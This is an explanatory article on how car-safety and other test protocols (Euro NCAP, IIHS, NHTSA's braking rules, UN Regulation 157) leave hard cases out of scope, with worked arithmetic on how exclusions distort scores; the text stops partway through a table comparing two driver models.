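# How safety test protocols decide which hard cases fall outside their scope

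## In what ways can a test leave a case out?

A safety test protocol is a written set of rules that specifies what a laboratory tests, under which conditions, and how it scores the outcome. Carmakers, medical device companies and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use such tests to show that a product is safe enough to sell or release. No protocol can cover every situation the product will meet, and difficult situations are often left out.

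One such test concerns automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes a car when it detects an imminent collision. The laboratory drives a new car in a straight line at a set speed between 10 and 60 km/h. An adult-sized dummy crosses from the kerb at 5 km/h, timed so that the car will hit it unless the brakes come on. A car that stops in time gets full marks for that speed, and one that hits the dummy at low speed gets partial marks. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets out this test as part of the current rules of the European programme that tests and rates new cars for buyers.

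The test conditions are easy. The track is dry and nearly level, the tyres are new, the air is between 5 and 40 °C and the wind stays under 10 m/s. By day, the light exceeds 2,000 lux and the laboratory may not drive the car towards or away from direct sun. Other vehicles, people and street furniture that might disturb the sensors must be at least 5 metres from the car's path, and the background must be plain. The laboratory repeats the test at night with dipped headlights and prescribed lighting.

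So a good result does not show how the same car would perform on a wet road, in fog, against a low sun, on worn tyres, at 70 km/h, or in a street full of vans and other people. Other tests in the protocol cover some of these conditions (in one, a child runs out from behind parked cars), but many are not covered.

A test can leave cases out by dressing its dummy in only one outfit. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, dresses its standard dummies in black shirts and blue trousers. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), IIHS researchers tried other outfits on a dark track, with three 2023 models travelling at 25 mph (40 km/h). When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow under any of three levels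 of street lighting. The Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one. The Honda had earned an "advanced" grade, one step below the top, in IIHS's night-time evaluation. The American Automobile Association tested four newer models with full high-visibility clothing for *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). At night, the effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, depending on the car.

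### Scope, hard cases and exclusions

A protocol's scope is the set of situations in which its rules require or score performance. A hard case is a situation that can occur in use and in which the tested system is more likely to fail than in the average tested situation. Whether a case is hard therefore depends on the system as well as the situation. For example, a road worker in reflective strips was a hard case for the Honda and the Mazda, but barely one for the Subaru.

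An exclusion is any rule or choice that keeps a case from affecting the result, whether before or after the test. This includes both a protocol rule that excludes rain and an analyst's decision to drop a run from the data.

Quite different bodies make these choices. Euro NCAP and IIHS rate cars for buyers and cannot forbid a sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, rates cars too, but it also writes binding standards. The United Nations' World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes rules that many other countries apply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell in the US, drawing on technical standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). University researchers and AI companies write most AI benchmarks,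 which are collections of questions or tasks with rules for grading the answers, and no authority has to approve a benchmark's contents.

### Five routes out

A case can drop out of a test in five ways.

1. The scenario never gets onto the list. A scenario is a defined type of situation, such as a pedestrian crossing from behind a parked car, with speeds and positions as parameters. A pedestrian in reflective strips was not on IIHS's list. The body that runs the programme decides, often with industry in the room: Palao, Schram and colleagues, in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, describe three years of work by a group of test laboratories, vehicle manufacturers and technical experts. The group tried out many more variations than it adopted.

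2. A parameter range stops short of the case. Euro NCAP's pedestrian crossing tests end at 60 km/h, so a person who steps out in front of a car doing 70 does not count. The same people decide, but a reader is less likely to notice, because the scenario's name is still on the list. Limits also differ between bodies. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, gives 45 mph (72 km/h) as the upper speed for pedestrians in the US braking standard.

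3. The declared use or operating conditions rule the case out. A manufacturer who declares that a medical device is for adults need not show how it works on children. A developer who limits an automated driving system to motorways need not test it at junctions. The manufacturer makes this choice first, and a regulator may accept or refuse it. Regulators draw such lines themselves too: the US braking standard, in the online federal code eCFR, applies only to vehicles with a weight rating of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds), which leaves out heavy lorries.

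4. Someone discards the result after the test. The researchers behind *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin* started with 6,919 IIHS trials and analysed 5,894, having removed invalid trials, outliers and trials without AEB. That is 15% of the data. Here the analyst decides; in a rating, the laboratory does, under the programme's rules. If a car does worse in a Euro NCAP check than its maker predicted, the maker may pay for two more runs, and if the car succeeds in both, the laboratory records a pass.

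5. The case counts, but for very little, or on evidence that the manufacturer supplies. Bad weather has this status in Euro NCAP's pedestrian tests. The programme sets the weight and the manufacturer assembles the evidence.

The protocol includes bad weather, but a car whose braking stopped working in rain could still earn 99% of the points in the pedestrian crossing tests. These tests are worth 5 points in all, and half a point goes to "robustness layers", which are complications such as glare, roadside clutter or a slightly different walking speed. The ten layers that apply to these tests share the half point equally, so bad weather is worth 0.05 points, or 1% of the total.

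The laboratory does not check the claim in the rain either. Instead, the manufacturer submits data from real driving. Euro NCAP's *Field Data Template* (2026) has headings for the method, the dataset and the evidence that the system classified objects correctly. According to Palao and colleagues, some loss of performance is acceptable here as long as the function stays available.

Sampling differs from exclusion, although it also leaves most cases untested. The daytime test with the adult walking from the kerb has 30 combinations of car speed and impact point. The manufacturer predicts a result for each, and the laboratory checks five at random. The laboratory can pick any combination for which the manufacturer claims some performance, so a manufacturer that makes a false claim risks being caught, which it does not risk in an excluded case.

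### What an exclusion does to the result

Let e be the share of real cases that the test excludes. Let p_in be the system's success rate on the cases inside the scope, and p_out its success rate on the excluded ones. The overall success rate is then

P = (1 − e)·p_in + e·p_out

The test measures p_in but gives no information about p_out, which could be anything from 0 to 1. The test therefore shows only that P lies between (1 − e)·p_in and (1 − e)·p_in + e.

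Suppose a system passes 95% of its tests, and the tests represent 80% of the cases it will meet. The tested cases contribute 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 to its overall pass rate. The other 20% contribute between 0 and 0.20, so the overall pass rate is between 76% and 96%.

The width of that range is always e, whatever the tested performance. Running more tests inside the scope makes the estimate of p_in more precise but does not narrow the range. The true success rate can be at most one point above the advertised 95%, but it can be as much as 19 points below. If the excluded cases are hard, p_out is lower than p_in, so the true rate is below 95%. With a success rate of 50% on the excluded cases, for example, P is 86%, and ten of every 14 failures would happen in situations that nobody tested.

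p_out may well be the lower number, at least in cars. In research for the 2026 protocol, Euro NCAP's laboratories took simple scenarios and added a parked car or a few traffic cones along the road. Palao and colleagues report that some systems that had scored well in the baseline test then intervened far less. The research table covers only four vehicles, and the size of the effect differed between them.

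A small weight distorts the result in a similar way. Imagine that one pedestrian crossing in ten happens in rain, and that a car brakes perfectly in the dry and never in the wet. Its real success rate is 90%. With rain at 1% of the points, its score is 99%. (The one in ten is invented for the example; the 1% is Euro NCAP's.)

The formula gives an accurate result only if e is accurate. Because e is a share of what happens in the world, not of the test list, a protocol with forty scenarios may cover less of real traffic than one with ten. Estimating e requires crash records, hospital data or logs of how people use a product, and these may not exist yet for a new product.

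### Why some exclusion is unavoidable

Adriano Palao Bernal, who manages driver assistance testing at Euro NCAP, told Autonomous Vehicle International that "it's impossible to cover everything." If each of the ten robustness layers is treated as simply present or absent, the 30 combinations in that one daytime test become 30 × 2¹⁰, or 30,720, different runs. That is for one scenario and one car, and Euro NCAP assessed more than 120 vehicles in 2025.

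Cost is one reason to leave a case out, and repeatability is another. The same test on the same system must give the same result each time, which is difficult in fog because its thickness varies. Fairness also requires consistent conditions. If one manufacturer's car were tested in drizzle and a rival's in a downpour, the difference between their scores would be partly due to the weather. Some tests could also injure staff or wreck the equipment, which is one reason Euro NCAP leaves head-on collisions out of its regular track checks.

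A test can also leave out a case because the question is faulty. If the answer key to an AI benchmark question is wrong, a system that answers correctly loses the point, so keeping the question makes the score less accurate. Removing such questions is routine, as when reviewers cut a collection of programming tasks down to the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. But valid hard questions can be removed in the same way, because a question that every system gets wrong may be broken or just difficult.

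### Telling a sound exclusion from a harmful one

How harmful an exclusion is depends on how often the case occurs, how much harm it causes, and whether anyone else tests it. Leaving out a question with a wrong answer key does no harm, because the question corresponds to nothing in real use. Leaving out darkness is far more harmful, because real use often happens in the dark.

AAA estimates that about 77% of US pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened at night. Suppose a programme tests only by day, and a car avoids the dummy in 95% of runs. If we weight each case by the deaths it causes, the excluded share e is 0.77, and the car's true success rate could be anywhere from 22% to 99%, depending on how it performs at night. A buyer would learn almost nothing from that result about the car's chance of killing someone.

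AAA's night tests give a rough idea of the missing number. The cars it tested in 2019 never avoided the dummy at night, while the four newer models did so in 60% of runs. In the formula, those figures give an overall rate of 22% for the older cars and 68% for the newer ones. Both rates are rough estimates, because the 95% by day is an assumption and a single scenario at 40 km/h is poor evidence about all night-time deaths. In crash records, IIHS also found that pedestrian braking systems cut pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but had a negligible effect on dark roads.

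An exclusion of this size does less damage if another body tests the case, or if the same body returns to it later. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes running the institute's standard pedestrian evaluation in full darkness on eight small SUVs, including models with the top daylight grade. IIHS ratings now emphasise night-time performance. Reflective clothing is less well covered. Fewer people wear it, but many of them work in traffic, and IIHS and AAA tested it in research projects, not in ratings that manufacturers face every year.

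Leaving a case to another body also means depending on that body's timetable. The US braking standard covers pedestrians and low light, and it will bind every carmaker, including those that do poorly in voluntary ratings. In November 2026, NHTSA announced in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* that it was moving to delay the compliance deadline. Perez reports that the proposal would move the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, and quotes the agency's head as saying that the technology had not progressed as much as expected.

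## What reasons do car safety programmes give for leaving out a crash scenario?

NHTSA adds a safety technology to its ratings for car buyers only when the technology meets four conditions, which NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) sets out:

1. There is a known safety need.
2. System designs exist that can reduce the problem.
3. Existing or new designs have the potential to improve safety.
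4. There is an objective test of how well a system performs.

A type of crash that rarely hurts anyone fails the first condition, and few people would object to leaving it out. But NHTSA can also leave out a type of crash that kills many people if no car can yet prevent it or no laboratory can reliably stage it. Both obstacles are more common with hard cases, so the conditions tend to exclude those cases even if nobody at NHTSA intends that.

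NHTSA has used these conditions since at least 2008, when it added forward collision warning, which alerts the driver but does not brake, to its programme. In December 2015 it asked for comments on a longer list of additions, including pedestrian braking. Many commenters said the plans lacked detail, and some worried that the tests would not give the same results each time. Congress told the agency in 2021 to finish the process, and it issued its decision in December 2024, nine years after asking for comments. Annual US pedestrian deaths rose by 51% between 2001 and 2021, to 7,388, so the safety need was plain long before the agency acted.

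### Pedestrians by day and in the dark

The tests that NHTSA adopted in 2024 include six pedestrian scenarios. In four, a dummy crosses the road: an adult walks (in two versions), an adult runs, or a child runs out from behind an obstruction. In the other two, an adult dummy stands or walks in the car's lane with its back to the car. The car's speed rises from 10 to 60 km/h in steps of 10, but only to 40 km/h for the child in the dark. That makes 36 runs by day and 34 in the dark, and the laboratory does each once. If the car touches the dummy in any run, testing stops and the car gets no credit for that lighting condition.

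NHTSA's dark test runs use low beams and no streetlights. NHTSA left out streetlit roads because it reasoned that a system that works without streetlights will probably work with them, so one test can cover both. Between 2011 and 2015, 39% of pedestrian deaths happened on streetlit roads, slightly more than the 36% on unlit roads at night.

A programme can reasonably leave out an easier scenario if a harder test covers it. NHTSA had some evidence of this for lighting, since systems did slightly better under streetlights than without them in a limited set of trials. The same reasoning turned out to be wrong for speed. Toyota had suggested testing at one representative speed, and the highest would have been the natural choice. But NHTSA found in its research that some systems avoided the dummy at the highest speed and failed to activate at 10 km/h, so it kept every speed step.

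The carmaker FCA argued that NHTSA should test only under streetlights until the technology improved, because current cameras need light at the sides of the road and regulations prevent headlamps from providing it. This would have excluded unlit roads from the test because cars perform badly on them.

A smaller exclusion is that NHTSA tests collision warnings only at the middle setting, although in many cars the driver can choose how early the warning sounds. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, wanted NHTSA to test the least sensitive setting, to show buyers the worst case. Several carmakers wanted the factory default tested, because most drivers never change the setting. In a 2016 study by General Motors (GM), drivers had the default ("Far") on 59% of the time and the medium setting, which NHTSA would have tested, 17% of the time. NHTSA answered that buyers need comparable results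 and that Euro NCAP also uses the middle setting. It added that it would welcome carmakers making that setting the default.

### Turning cars, cyclists and motorcyclists

None of the six pedestrian scenarios has a turning car. The car-to-car braking tests involve only a car straight ahead that is stopped, moving more slowly or braking. No braking test includes a cyclist or motorcyclist.

When NHTSA asked whether its testing should go further, IIHS proposed tests with turning cars, large trucks and motorcycles. IIHS acknowledged that most such crashes are rare, but said that those in which a car with automatic braking hit a large truck or a motorcycle made up about 40% of fatal rear-end crashes. Dynamic Research, a test laboratory, noted that 5,579 motorcyclists were killed in 2020. It had also tested collision warnings with a motorcycle target, and in many cases the car failed to detect the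 target or detected it much later than it would have detected a car.

Carmakers opposed most of the additional tests. GM and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade association whose members include GM, Toyota and Volkswagen, said that more complicated warning tests would make results vary more without showing buyers any meaningful difference between cars. They also expected little benefit from extra rear-end braking tests, since current systems already prevent so many rear-end crashes. The Alliance added that turning scenarios might require cameras with a wider view, more radars and new software.

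Part of the disagreement is over whether to count crashes or deaths, because the extra scenarios would add little to the number of crashes covered but a lot to the number of deaths. The point about cameras and radars is really about cost. That may be a fair concern, but much of the purpose of a rating is to get carmakers to fit better equipment.

For collision warnings, NHTSA declined to add any scenarios "at this time". It said it would add scenarios to its plans as research data came in, as it drafted objective test procedures and as the technology matured. Its ten-year roadmap gives dates for some of them:

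| Braking tests for | Research | Final decision | First model year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclists and motorcyclists travelling along the car's path | 2024–2025 | 2025–2026 | 2028 |
| Cyclists and motorcyclists at intersections | 2025–2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Intersection crashes generally | 2025–2027 | 2029 | 2032 |
| Pedestrians, at other speeds and in additional scenarios | 2026–2028 | 2030 | 2033 |

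If NHTSA keeps to these dates, the US ratings will not cover crashes in which a turning car hits a pedestrian until model year 2033 at the earliest. The dates also depend on the four conditions, which an addition must meet before the agency will propose it.

Euro NCAP already rates cars on turning scenarios and on collisions with cyclists and motorcyclists. The test procedures and test targets therefore exist, and some cars can score points in these tests. NHTSA may have good reasons to check a European test against American crashes and cars before adopting it. Those checks take time and staff, but the scenarios can be tested.

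### Should most cars be able to pass before a test begins?

NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) delayed the start of the new US tests from model year 2026 to model year 2027. The Alliance had asked for a delay of at least a year, complaining of unanswered technical questions and less than a year's notice. It also said that NHTSA had not published the procedure for a separate test of how badly a car's front injures a pedestrian. NHTSA accepted much of this, and wanted time to finish trial runs on model year 2025 cars and correct any errors or ambiguities they revealed. Model year 2026 cars can still earn credit for pedestrian braking if the manufacturer attests that they pass.

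NHTSA rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass a test when it is introduced. It said the ratings exist to inform buyers and to reward cars that exceed the legal minimum. According to its figures, about 6% of vehicles had a collision warning system that met the criteria when it added the technology to the ratings in 2011, and 92% did by 2023. For automatic braking behind another car, the share rose from under 5% in 2017 to over 80% in model year 2023.

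These figures are evidence against waiting until a technology is mature, although the ratings were not the only reason for the improvement. Twenty carmakers had also promised to fit automatic braking to nearly all their US vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds, and IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that they have done so. NHTSA's second condition is met once some design can deal with the problem, which was already the case when only one car in twenty passed.

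### The dispute over the federal braking standard

A car that fails a rating test loses a check mark, but one that fails a binding standard cannot be sold, so carmakers fight much harder over what a standard includes. In May 2024, NHTSA issued its braking standard, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, which requires a car to be able to avoid touching a vehicle in front at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h).

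Automatic braking is difficult at high speed because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With firm braking at 8 metres per second squared, a car needs about 12 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 48 metres from 100 km/h. At the higher speed, the system therefore has to start braking four times as far from the obstacle, when the driver might still steer around it. A mistaken stop at that speed is also dangerous.

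The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' association, asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule. In November 2024 the agency made minor changes, such as correcting an error in the test with a hidden pedestrian, and denied the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). The Alliance then challenged the rule in court, filing its *Petition for Review* (2025) on 17 January. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the Alliance called the rule "practically impossible with available technology" and singled out the 62 mph requirement as unrealistic.

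Supporters of the rule disagreed. In Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule*, William Wallace, the organisation's director of safety advocacy, said NHTSA had already shown that the standard was feasible and had still given carmakers five years to bring their weaker systems up to it. He also called the performance of new models uneven.

The two sides may mean different things by "available technology". If the best system on sale can pass, the technology exists, and uneven performance is a reason to have a rule. But a carmaker has to get every model, including the cheap ones, through every required run without making them brake unnecessarily. Settling the matter would require data on how many current models pass all the runs and how often those same models brake by mistake.

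The 62 mph figure looks less extreme beside NHTSA's rating tests, which the agency designed to be compatible with the standard. In those tests, the car has to brake entirely by itself only at speeds up to 80 km/h. At 90 and 100 km/h, a robot also presses the brake pedal about one second after the car's warning.

The court has not ruled on any of this. The Department of Transportation asked for a pause in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. The court agreed four days later, and the case was still on hold when the law firm Nelson Mullins published *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*. Shepardson (2025) reports in *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* that NHTSA said in September 2025 it planned to give carmakers two more years to meet the "challenging aspects of the standard".

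The formal proposal followed on 24 November 2026. It would move the deadline to September 2031 for most carmakers and to September 2032 for small manufacturers. NHTSA is taking comments for 60 days after publication and has asked for data on whether the requirements are practicable and on the risks of unexpected braking. The legal deadline remains September 2029 until the agency adopts the change.

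NHTSA's main evidence is preliminary rating tests of model year 2025 cars, which had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The press release gives no pass rates. Carmakers must have designed most of those cars before the rule existed, and they still had more than four years to comply. The results show that the cars were not ready in 2025, but they are weaker evidence of what carmakers could have ready by 2029.

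Safety campaigners objected to the delay. Perez quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which found it odd that the same department was speeding up approval of driverless cars, since those also rely on automatic braking.

NHTSA considers a rating test useful when most cars fail it, because it will push carmakers to improve, but when cars have trouble with the binding standard, the agency treats that as a reason to wait. The difference is defensible, because a standard that no carmaker could meet would halt sales. But nearly every new car in the US now has some form of automatic braking, and the dispute is about the hard cases of high speeds and darkness, which the proposal would leave outside the binding requirements for two more years.

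### How Euro NCAP chose its 2026 variations

According to Palao and colleagues, Euro NCAP added a variation to its 2026 protocol only if it was relevant to the causes of real crashes, it challenged current systems, and laboratories could repeat it.

Euro NCAP's criteria resemble NHTSA's except in how they treat what cars can already do. NHTSA requires that some design can handle the problem, while Euro NCAP looks for variations that are difficult for current designs. A test that every car passes would therefore meet NHTSA's conditions but do badly on Euro NCAP's.

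The working group put its candidate scenarios into a table called the "Crash Avoidance Mega-Matrix". Each row is a scenario, and the columns are things that could vary: the car's speed, the point of impact, the driver's behaviour, the type, speed, heading and appearance of the other party, the weather, the light, roadside clutter, and objects that block the view. In one draft, the row for a pedestrian crossing from the kerb lists a child instead of an adult, a faster walk, a slanted path, reflective or dark clothing, low sun, a litter bin at the roadside and a second pedestrian standing nearby.

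The group then widened the ranges of speed and impact point. In one scenario, the test car follows another car that brakes. The old protocol had one combination of speeds and one impact point, with two following distances and two braking rates, which made four cases. The new one has eleven speed combinations and seven impact points, which make 77. The two totals are not fully comparable, because the 77 cases do not count variations in following distance and braking rate, which can be added to them.

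Euro NCAP divides these cases into a standard range, which is the basic requirement, and an extended range, which has higher speeds or smaller overlaps between the vehicles. Palao and colleagues report that roughly 80% of the points go to the standard range, and roughly 10% each to the extended range and the robustness layers.

Five of the layers concern how the car decides and acts. One replaces the steering robot with a human-like driver, and the other four slightly change the target's speed, acceleration, starting position or heading. For each scenario, the laboratory applies one of these layers, chosen at random, during its check runs. If the car does worse than the manufacturer predicted, it loses that layer for that scenario, and the laboratory continues testing without the layer.

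A random draw lets a programme check many claims with few tests, but how well it deters false claims depends on the penalty. Suppose that all five layers apply in six scenarios, and that a manufacturer wrongly claims the same layer in all six. Each draw has a one in five chance of picking the false claim, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. The only penalty that Palao and colleagues describe is losing the credit for that layer in that scenario. With that penalty alone, the manufacturer still keeps four-fifths of the undeserved credit on average.

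The other layers concern what the car can perceive. For most of them, as for bad weather, Euro NCAP accepts the manufacturer's own data. It may check some on a track, including darkness, clutter, blocked views and glare from another car's headlamps, but it plans no track checks for low sun, unusual types of vehicle or unusual clothing. Reflective clothing was in the draft matrix, but in the final protocol it could count only as part of a general "appearance" layer, based on the manufacturer's evidence. Palao and colleagues concede that the programme is "not fully independent" on these points and call the arrangement transitional.

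Other exclusions are a matter of timing rather than of a scenario's importance or whether a laboratory can stage it. In the low-speed tests, which include pulling away from a standstill and opening a door into a cyclist's path, Euro NCAP widened the range of speeds and positions but postponed the layers to 2029. Palao and colleagues expect poor light and cluttered scenery to matter in these situations too. They say the postponement allows the approach to be introduced gradually, and that the phased plan in general gives industry a predictable timetable.

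In a lane-keeping scenario where the car drifts towards oncoming traffic, performance fell most when the laboratory moved the impact point so that the car had to recognise the other vehicle earlier. Euro NCAP also capped this variation, so that the collision is never more than three seconds away when the car crosses the line. It argues that earlier intervention would be unrealistic and would encourage oversensitive systems. That is plausible, since a car that steers too early would annoy drivers. But the cap could do harm if many real head-on crashes begin more than three seconds before impact.

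### What a car keeps if it fails everything else

Let s be the share of the standard-range points that a car earns, x its share of the extended-range points and r its share of the points for layers. Its score out of 100 is then roughly

S = 80s + 10x + 10r

A car that is perfect in the standard range but fails everything beyond it has s = 1 and x = r = 0, so it scores 80 points. A car that gets only three-quarters of the standard-range points but is perfect beyond that range also scores 80 (60 + 10 + 10). A buyer who sees only the total cannot tell them apart, although the first copes only with the basic conditions and the second does equally well when conditions change.

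A car earns points for layers in a scenario only if it has at least half of the standard-range points there, so layers cannot make up for poor performance in the standard range. No equivalent rule requires a car that does well in the standard range to earn points for layers, and Palao and colleagues acknowledge that such a car can still get a moderate to good overall rating without them. They expect later protocols to give robustness more weight.

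The 80% applies to frontal and lane-departure collisions as a general principle. Crash avoidance is only one of four parts of the rating, alongside safe driving, protection in a crash and help after it. Each part has its own minimum score for each star level, so a high score in one part does not make up for a low score in another.

### How good is the repeatability argument?

Both programmes insist on repeatable tests. Repeatability matters to carmakers under the US scoring rule because a car must get through all 36 of NHTSA's daytime runs to earn the check mark. Suppose a car avoids the dummy 99% of the time in every kind of run, and the runs are independent. Its chance of getting through all 36 is 0.99³⁶, or about 70%. If the laboratory tested two such cars, there would be a 42% chance that only one earned the check mark.

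A result like that misleads buyers, who see a difference where there is none. It also hurts the manufacturer, whose engineers cannot tell whether a redesign helped or they were lucky the second time. Adding scenarios makes the problem worse. One more scenario with six speeds would cut the same car's chance from 70% to 66%, even if it were as repeatable as the old ones. So GM and the Alliance have a point that extra tests add variation.

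But much of this variation comes from the scoring. Under Euro NCAP's retest rule, two successful reruns cancel a failure, so a car that succeeds in 99% of runs would get through all 36 US runs 99% of the time. The rule would also pass more of the less reliable cars. A car that succeeds in only 95% of runs would get through 84% of the time, compared with 16% under the present rule. Partial marks would also keep a single unlucky run from deciding the result. A programme can therefore add scenarios and still give stable results if it changes how it adds up the score.

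Leaving cases out also causes error, of a kind that repetition does not reduce. In the notation of the earlier formula for the overall success rate, a perfectly repeatable test overstates the car's real success rate by

e × (p_in − p_out)

In the earlier example, the car succeeds in 95% of cases inside the scope and 50% of the excluded fifth, so its true success rate is 86%. A test limited to the scope overstates that rate by 9 percentage points, however many times the laboratory repeats it. If a test instead draws its runs at random from everything that happens on real roads, its typical error after n runs is √(0.86 × 0.14 / n). That is also about 9 points after 15 runs, and it shrinks with further runs. On these figures, 15 random runs estimate the true rate about as accurately as any number of runs inside the scope.

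Buyers mostly want to compare cars, and a clean test is better for that. If every car's score drops by the same amount outside the scope, the clean test overstates them all equally and still ranks them correctly. The ranking goes wrong when the drops differ, as they did in Euro NCAP's research. If a second car also scores 95% inside the scope but 90% outside it, its true rate is 94%, 8 points above the first car's, but the clean test shows a tie. The messy test would need about 28 runs per car to bring the typical error in the comparison down to 8 points.

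No laboratory can really sample its test runs from real traffic, and repeating a test removes only random error. If one laboratory's fog is always thicker than another's, a car tested there will look worse no matter how many runs it gets. The repeatability argument for leaving out a scenario is therefore strongest for fog, rain and low sun. It is much weaker for a turning car, a motorcycle target or a parked van, because a laboratory can put those in the same place every time.

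To find out whether a scenario's results vary because of noise or because cars perform differently, a programme can run the same car through it many times. If one car's results vary as much as the results of different cars do, the scenario is too noisy to rank them. If each car performs consistently but the cars differ from one another, buyers could use the results. The widely varying detection rates in Dynamic Research's motorcycle trials are worth checking this way. Repeated runs would also test the prediction by GM and the Alliance that complicated tests would reveal no meaningful differences between cars.

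## When does a regulation declare a crash unpreventable?

Rating programmes exclude a case by leaving it off their list of scenarios. UN Regulation 157 instead covers every situation the car meets, except crashes that count as unpreventable.

The regulation concerns automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways without the driver's help, although the driver must be ready to take over. The original version, in force since 2021, allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, and since 2023 the limit has been 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle rules, counts 59 contracting parties that apply it. (A broader regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, reached its final text in June 2026.)

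Under *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), an automated lane-keeping system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The definition of "preventable" therefore affects which crashes a car can have and still win approval. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that this wording accepts some residual risk. The UK proposed new wording for the clause in May 2026, but GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) shows that the proposal keeps the same test.

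### The cut-in rule

In a cut-in, a slower car changes lanes and ends up just in front of the automated car. The automated car must avoid a collision if three conditions hold:

1. The other car keeps a constant speed, which is lower than the automated car's.
2. Its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it reaches a reference point. It reaches that point when the outside of its nearest front tyre is 0.3 metres past the lane marking.
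3. The time to collision at the reference point is greater than v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s.

Here v_rel is the difference in speed between the cars, and the time to collision is the gap between them divided by v_rel.

The formula follows from braking distance. A car behind another that keeps a constant speed only has to lose the difference in speed. If it brakes at a rate b, that takes v_rel/b seconds. The cars approach each other at v_rel/2 on average during that time, so the gap shrinks by v_rel²/(2b). If braking starts after a delay t, the gap shrinks by another v_rel × t. To avoid contact, the gap at the start must be larger than

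v_rel²/(2b) + v_rel × t

Dividing by v_rel gives the minimum time to collision, v_rel/(2b) + t. The rule uses b = 6 m/s² and t = 0.35 s.

Suppose the automated car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the car cutting in. The threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which is a gap of 11.8 metres at that speed difference. The automated car must therefore avoid a car that cuts in 12 metres ahead, but the rule does not apply to one that cuts in 11 metres ahead. At a difference of 20 m/s, the threshold rises to about 2 seconds, or 40 metres.

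These numbers came out of a negotiation. Germany submitted a paper in February 2020 explaining the cut-in requirements, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) records that the terms of the formula were still an open item when the UN working party met. The resulting requirement is not very demanding. One of the regulation's own models of a human driver brakes at 7.6 m/s². With that braking and the same delay, a car travelling 10 m/s faster than the one cutting in would need a gap of only 10.1 metres to avoid hitting it. In *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024) found examples in the regulation where even a simple real system could do better than required, and could not tell whether the drafters had intended this.

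The other two conditions exclude some hard cases, such as a driver who cuts in and then brakes, or one who swerves suddenly. A swerving car that starts 30 cm from the marking and moves sideways at 1 m/s reaches the reference point in about 0.6 seconds, too soon for the rule to apply.

### Pedestrians

The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier or other physical separation from oncoming traffic. People do still end up on foot there, for example after a breakdown, so the regulation has a pedestrian rule. The car must avoid a pedestrian if all of the following are true:

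- Nothing blocks the view of the pedestrian.
- The pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h.
- The point of impact would be within 0.2 metres of the car's centre line.
- The car is doing no more than 60 km/h.

The rule does not cover someone who runs or who steps out from behind a stopped lorry. Above 60 km/h, the system only has to "implement strategies to reduce the potential for a collision".

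The pedestrian rule in *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) originally applied up to the system's maximum speed, which could be no higher than 60 km/h. The UN later raised that maximum to 130 km/h but left the pedestrian rule's limit at 60 km/h, so the rule now covers less than half of the permitted speed range.

A limit has a physical justification. By the arithmetic of the cut-in rule, a car doing 60 km/h has to react 1.7 seconds before impact, when a pedestrian walking at 5 km/h is 2.4 metres from the car's centre line, just outside a lane 3.5 metres wide. At 130 km/h, the car has to react 3.4 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian is 4.7 metres from the centre line and may be on the hard shoulder. A car that braked hard for everyone walking there would brake needlessly very often. But this does not justify setting the limit at exactly 60 km/h, and the car must still stop for a person standing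 still in its lane at any speed it is allowed to drive.

### Two imaginary drivers

When a situation falls outside the specific rules, the system must do at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" could. It also must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy because a crash is coming.

An approval authority (the national body that approves vehicles for sale) may use two computer models as guidance when deciding what such a driver could prevent. The authority simulates the situation with a model controlling the car, and if the car crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable. Both models cover three situations: a car cutting in, a car ahead changing lanes and revealing an obstacle, and a car ahead braking suddenly.

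The regulation calls them performance models 1 and 2, but "fixed-delay model" and "fuzzy model" are easier to remember. In a cut-in, they work as follows:

| | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | the other car's centre is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane | the cars' predicted paths conflict and the gap is shorter than a comfortable stop would need |
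| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Brakes only if | the time to collision is under 2 s | either of its two risk scores is above zero |
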